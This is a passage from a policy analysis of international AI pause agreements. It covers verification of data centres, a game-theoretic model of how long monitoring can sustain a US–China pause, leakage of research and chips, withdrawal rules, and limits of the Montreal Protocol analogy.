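| Whistleblower programmes | Any kind of violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Any kind of violation | People may lie successfully |
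| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | Others may not believe the accuser |

Methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Technical methods would be more precise, but a determined government could probably get around them until researchers make much more progress. Simpler physical checks are closer to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that countries could jointly monitor what enters and leaves data centres within two years, using fences and cameras that are mostly already in place. This would reveal whether chips had moved, but not what they were computing.

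The American defence institute NIPP (2026) thinks the whole approach is a mistake. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over chips, factories and talent. It also argues that China, being behind, gains most by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. The first point is partly right, because the same chips can run a hospital's booking system or train a frontier model, so counting them isn't enough. Baker and colleagues therefore want to check what the chips do, which is the part that needs the most research. The second point applies to any country that is behind, and is a reason to insist on good verification.

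### How long monitoring can hold a pause together

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, works out how much monitoring a pause would need. It starts with a prisoners' dilemma between a leader and a follower. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

Monitoring finds a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month. If it does so within w months, the other country still has time to restart its own programme, and both get 1. It would want to restart, because racing is worth 1 and waiting only 0.6. The chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw), so neither country gains by cheating if

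$$m \ge \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{3.2-1}{2.5-1} \approx \frac{0.383}{w}$$

With a 12-month window, this takes about 0.032 findings a month, which gives a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheater in time. That makes cheating unattractive on average, but about two in three attempts would still succeed. A government that feared domination by its rival might want much better odds.

Monitoring at this level turns the dilemma into a coordination game, so the countries also need to expect each other to comply.

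Monitoring that produces m findings a month costs each country 27m, and a joint pause gains each country 1.5, so neither will pay for more than about 0.056 findings a month. The pause can therefore last only while the window is longer than about 6.9 months. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind but at first needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. The stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, however, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster.

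| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In Gan's example, after about 19 months of a pause, the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start. If both countries also commit to verified safety research, the limit is 25.5 months. Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, has the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. A pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring or larger gains from cooperation than Gan's example assumes.

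These dates depend on Gan's illustrative payoffs. In the model, a breakout also succeeds once the follower passes the leader's frozen position. If the prize went only to the first country to build AI better than the top human experts, the follower in this example would not win it, because the leader would restart on schedule and still get there first. The model also doesn't allow countries to return to the pause after a breach, although Barrett's work on punishment suggests that they might prefer to.

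The model does give negotiators a reason to be careful about offering chips as a pull incentive. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no pause would hold at the original monitoring cost. A treaty that offered China chips would therefore need better monitoring than one that offered something else. Limiting the production of new chips during the pause would also help. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a badly run pause could leave the world worse off, because political support and the leader's advantage would be gone and more unused computing power would be available for a faster and more dangerous restart.

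### Leakage through research, chips and talent

Even if every member complies at home, the restricted work can move elsewhere. According to MIRI, researchers might emigrate, members might secretly pay for work abroad, and outsiders might design better chips or more efficient training methods. Companies outside the treaty could also undercut companies inside it, which would then lobby their governments to leave.

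MIRI's proposal would forbid members' citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere. It would offer AI researchers paid work on safer projects, which would make them more expensive for outsiders to hire. Members would stop supplying chips to outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

Knowledge is the hardest leak to stop, because better training methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ after two years and 4 × 10²³ after five. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* concludes that chip controls only delay dangerous projects. Members could keep lowering the legal limit, and some researchers recommend reviewing it every couple of months. But a lower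 limit covers more universities and ordinary businesses, which makes inspections more expensive and mistaken accusations more likely.

As a last resort, MIRI's plan allows members to sabotage or destroy a dangerous project, including one in a country that never joined. A country that believed this threat might avoid building superintelligence without signing the agreement. It might also hide its work better or prepare for war. If it signed because members had threatened to attack, it could later argue that its consent was void under the *Vienna Convention*.

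An outsider that catches up also gives members a reason to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that members be able to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could respond before a newcomer with enough chips had finished one. MIRI would instead require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to help disable its own AI clusters.

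Finke's rule makes joining less risky, and Finke argues that a country is more likely to break a treaty if it has no acceptable way to leave. But a large state could also use the rule to withdraw and resume the race legally. Under MIRI's rule, a country that left would lose much of its AI industry, which would discourage withdrawal and probably ratification too.

### How far the Montreal comparison holds

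In a forum discussion of the Montreal Protocol that Dlal began, one participant called ozone an exceptionally easy problem, with few producers and simple substitutes. Another replied that a few companies also control AI. The comparison is fair on supply, since a country shut out of the market would find advanced chips even harder to replace than CFCs, at least until China can make chips of the same quality.

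The comparison with CFCs is weaker on substitutes. Existing models and specialised systems can do much of what people want from AI, but they don't replace what developers are racing to build, a system more capable than anyone else's. CFCs also had little military value. AI is closer to nuclear technology in that respect, and access to civilian reactors did not sway governments that strongly wanted nuclear weapons.

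Existing chip controls weaken the threat of a trade ban. Suppose controls have already ended half the trade between the two large states in the example, and joining would not restore it. If only the other large state has joined, a large state now gets 2.6 by joining and 3.1 by staying out, so it stays out. It would join only after most of the smaller states had. If the controls have ended all trade between the two large states, each stays out whatever the others do. The United States could restore the incentive to join by promising to lift the controls if China complied, but the new chips would leave the United States less time to respond to cheating.

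Chip controls also don't put pressure on the United States, which holds most of the power to impose them. It led other countries in restricting CFCs, but its president has refused to slow down on AI. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in principle withhold chipmaking machines, chips or memory from American companies, but they are American partners and would suffer heavily if they tried. The United States is therefore unlikely to accept limits unless it sees racing as a threat to itself and trusts that it could detect Chinese cheating in time.
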